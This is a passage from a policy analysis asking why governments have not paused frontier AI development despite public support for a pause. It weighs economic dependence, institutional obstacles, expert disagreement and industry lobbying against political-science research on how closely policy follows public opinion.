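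The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. British ministers met the AI industry and its allies far more often than they met ControlAI. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. Because he had already left office, the appointments are little evidence of what shaped his decisions as prime minister.

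New York's RAISE Act became weaker while the industry campaigned against it. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the bill would have required safety plans and incident reports and prohibited the release of "high-risk models". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes. The final law kept the plans and reports but dropped the prohibition, which was the part closest to a binding limit. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Lobbying probably contributed to these changes, but Hochul also wanted the law to match California's.

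Time magazine obtained documents in 2023 showing that OpenAI had asked European officials not to classify general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. The AI Act does not classify them that way, though other companies and some governments also wanted similar changes.

The industry also loses some policy fights. Companies failed to persuade Congress to ban state regulation of AI, as Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* notes, and the government used export controls in June 2026 to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) lists the companies' main concerns that summer as data centres, open models and rules for releasing models, but does not list a pause. Companies had little need to campaign against a bill with three known supporters, so lobbying explains weak oversight laws better than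 it explains the lack of a pause.

### Committees, vetoes and treaties

Committees, the filibuster (which takes 60 Senate votes to end) and the president's veto could each block a bill to pause AI. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators present. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although large majorities of the public supported it. Presidents can sometimes avoid the two-thirds requirement by submitting an agreement to both chambers for approval by ordinary majorities, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 with an interim agreement on missiles with the Soviet Union.

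These obstacles would matter a great deal if most of Congress wanted a pause, but they do not explain why only three members are known to support both a pause and a ban. Members often sponsor bills that have no realistic chance of becoming law, to show voters what they stand for. For example, bills for a single public health insurer have repeatedly attracted more than 100 House sponsors.

The president also has powers that bypass Congress, as the June export controls showed. Courts might not let him use them for a general pause, but he has not tried. Britain and China have not adopted a pause either, although their governments face fewer legislative obstacles. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass most laws it wants, because the House of Lords can usually only delay them, and China's leaders face no filibuster.

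Obstacles to legislation can also protect limits on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Cato Institute expects stalemate in Washington to shift more activity to the states, where legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills over the last two sessions. States can't negotiate a treaty with China, though they can regulate companies within their borders.

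No specialised organisation has authority over the world's computing power, which is a further obstacle to a global compute cap. Governments can create such an organisation when they want one. President Eisenhower proposed an international nuclear agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Compute therefore lacks a similar body partly because governments are reluctant to accept limits.

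### Disagreement among experts

Conflicting expert advice gives officials a reason, or at least an excuse, to wait. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers in late 2023 were split over the pace of progress. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and even those who agree that it is dangerous can disagree about what governments should do. Amodei and Yoshua Bengio both take loss of control seriously, but Bengio signed the 2023 call for a pause and Amodei considers a pause undesirable.

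Governments have acted without a scientific consensus before. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when scientists were still working out what caused the hole in the ozone layer. Climate scientists have agreed for decades about the main cause of global warming, but governments have cut emissions slowly. Replacing a few chemicals was far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, which suggests that the cost of acting can matter more than how much experts agree.

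Expert uncertainty works better as an explanation for Britain's position than for that of the United States. Prime Minister Burnham's advisers said they were uncertain, and he proposed safeguards without a pause. Trump says that the dangers experts describe will not happen, rather than that the experts are divided.

### Whether policy follows public opinion

All four explanations assume that governments would normally do what most people want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested that assumption in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, and recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

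Gilens and Page found that the opinions of middle-income people, the opinions of affluent people and the positions of interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. When they considered all three together, the opinions of middle-income people had almost no separate effect. The coefficient for middle-income people was 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. A coefficient of 0.76 means that moving from the lowest to the highest support among the affluent raised a policy's estimated chance of adoption by 76 percentage points.

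Three critics, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the middle and affluent groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent group got its way 53% of the time and the middle group 47%. Gilens had already answered a similar objection by Peter Enns, arguing that ordinary people have no influence of their own if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. Both sides may be right, since people can often get the policies they prefer without having caused them.

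Policy changes often fail even when most people support them. In Gilens and Page's data, changes favoured by narrow majorities were adopted about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support only 43% of the time. At those rates, a measure with the 64% to 68% support that some polls found for a pause would have a little over a one-in-three chance of being adopted within four years. Counting from the March 2023 letter, those four years end in March 2027. The lack of a pause so far would therefore be unsurprising even without the AI industry's money or competition with China.

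Policy follows majority opinion more often on issues that voters pay attention to. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips's *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) compared opinion and law on 39 policies in the American states. State law matched the majority view only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) similarly argues that companies win most easily on technical subjects that voters ignore. AI's low salience in the 2026 elections fits that pattern, as does the success of data-centre measures once voters could decide on them directly.

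### What officials believe

Officials may misjudge what the public wants. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged them more. The survey did not cover AI, but record lobbying since then gives staff more contact with AI companies.

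Evidence about officials' own views of AI comes mostly from lower levels of government. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Most supported government oversight, and Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI. These officials do not regulate frontier training, and the second survey is now three years old. Researchers do not seem to have published any survey of whether members of Congress, British ministers or Chinese officials privately favour a pause.

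### The case for refusing a pause

Some officials may understand both the polls and the danger and still think a pause would do more harm than good. Their argument is respectable, because voters elect representatives partly to study questions that most people have no time for, and a poll respondent who supports a pause isn't responsible for any lost jobs, smaller pensions or delayed medicines that result. People who fear a catastrophe can still reject a pause, as Amodei does.

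A rough calculation shows where such an official would disagree with Sanders. If a one-year pause eliminated AI's contribution to growth, and that contribution would otherwise have stayed at 0.73 percentage points, the country would lose about 0.73% of a year's GDP. If a catastrophe would cost ten years' GDP, the pause would break even by reducing the probability of catastrophe by 0.07 percentage points. Someone who thinks China would carry on, or that researchers would learn little during the year, could put the reduction at zero. The calculation leaves out falling share prices and delayed discoveries, which could make the cost much higher.

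Officials can also cite polls to defend rejecting a pause. Most respondents in the AI Policy Institute's June survey preferred regulatory guardrails to a halt, so a government that passed strict oversight instead of a pause would arguably be following the public. The European Union has done roughly this, but the United States has not, although the same survey found strong support for mandatory testing. American officials who appeal to their own judgment therefore have a better case against a pause than against a testing law.

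### Ranking the explanations

| Rank | Explanation | Best evidence | Fits best | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economic dependence | Trump names lost value as a reason | United States since 2025 | Any country in 2023 |
| 2 | Institutions | No authority over global compute; high thresholds in the Senate | A global cap; an American law or treaty | Domestic limits in Britain and China |
| 3 | Expert disagreement | Researchers split over pace in 2023 | Britain; most governments in 2023 | United States under Trump |
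| 4 | Lobbying | Changes to the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act | Weak oversight in New York and the EU | A pause in any country |

Economic dependence ranks first because the US president, who could veto a pause, has cited it as a reason not to have one. Institutions rank second because they would probably block a pause in the United States even if Congress became much more favourable, although there has been little for them to block so far. Lobbying would rank higher as an explanation for why the United States has no federal testing law.

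There is no strong evidence for any of the four explanations in China's case. Advisers there say development comes first, which supports an economic explanation, but the leadership has not explained its reasoning, and Chinese companies publish no lobbying disclosures like those in Washington. For Norway, Canada and other countries without leading developers, the most convincing of the four explanations is their lack of authority over foreign companies. It explains why they cannot impose a pause, though they could still ask for one.
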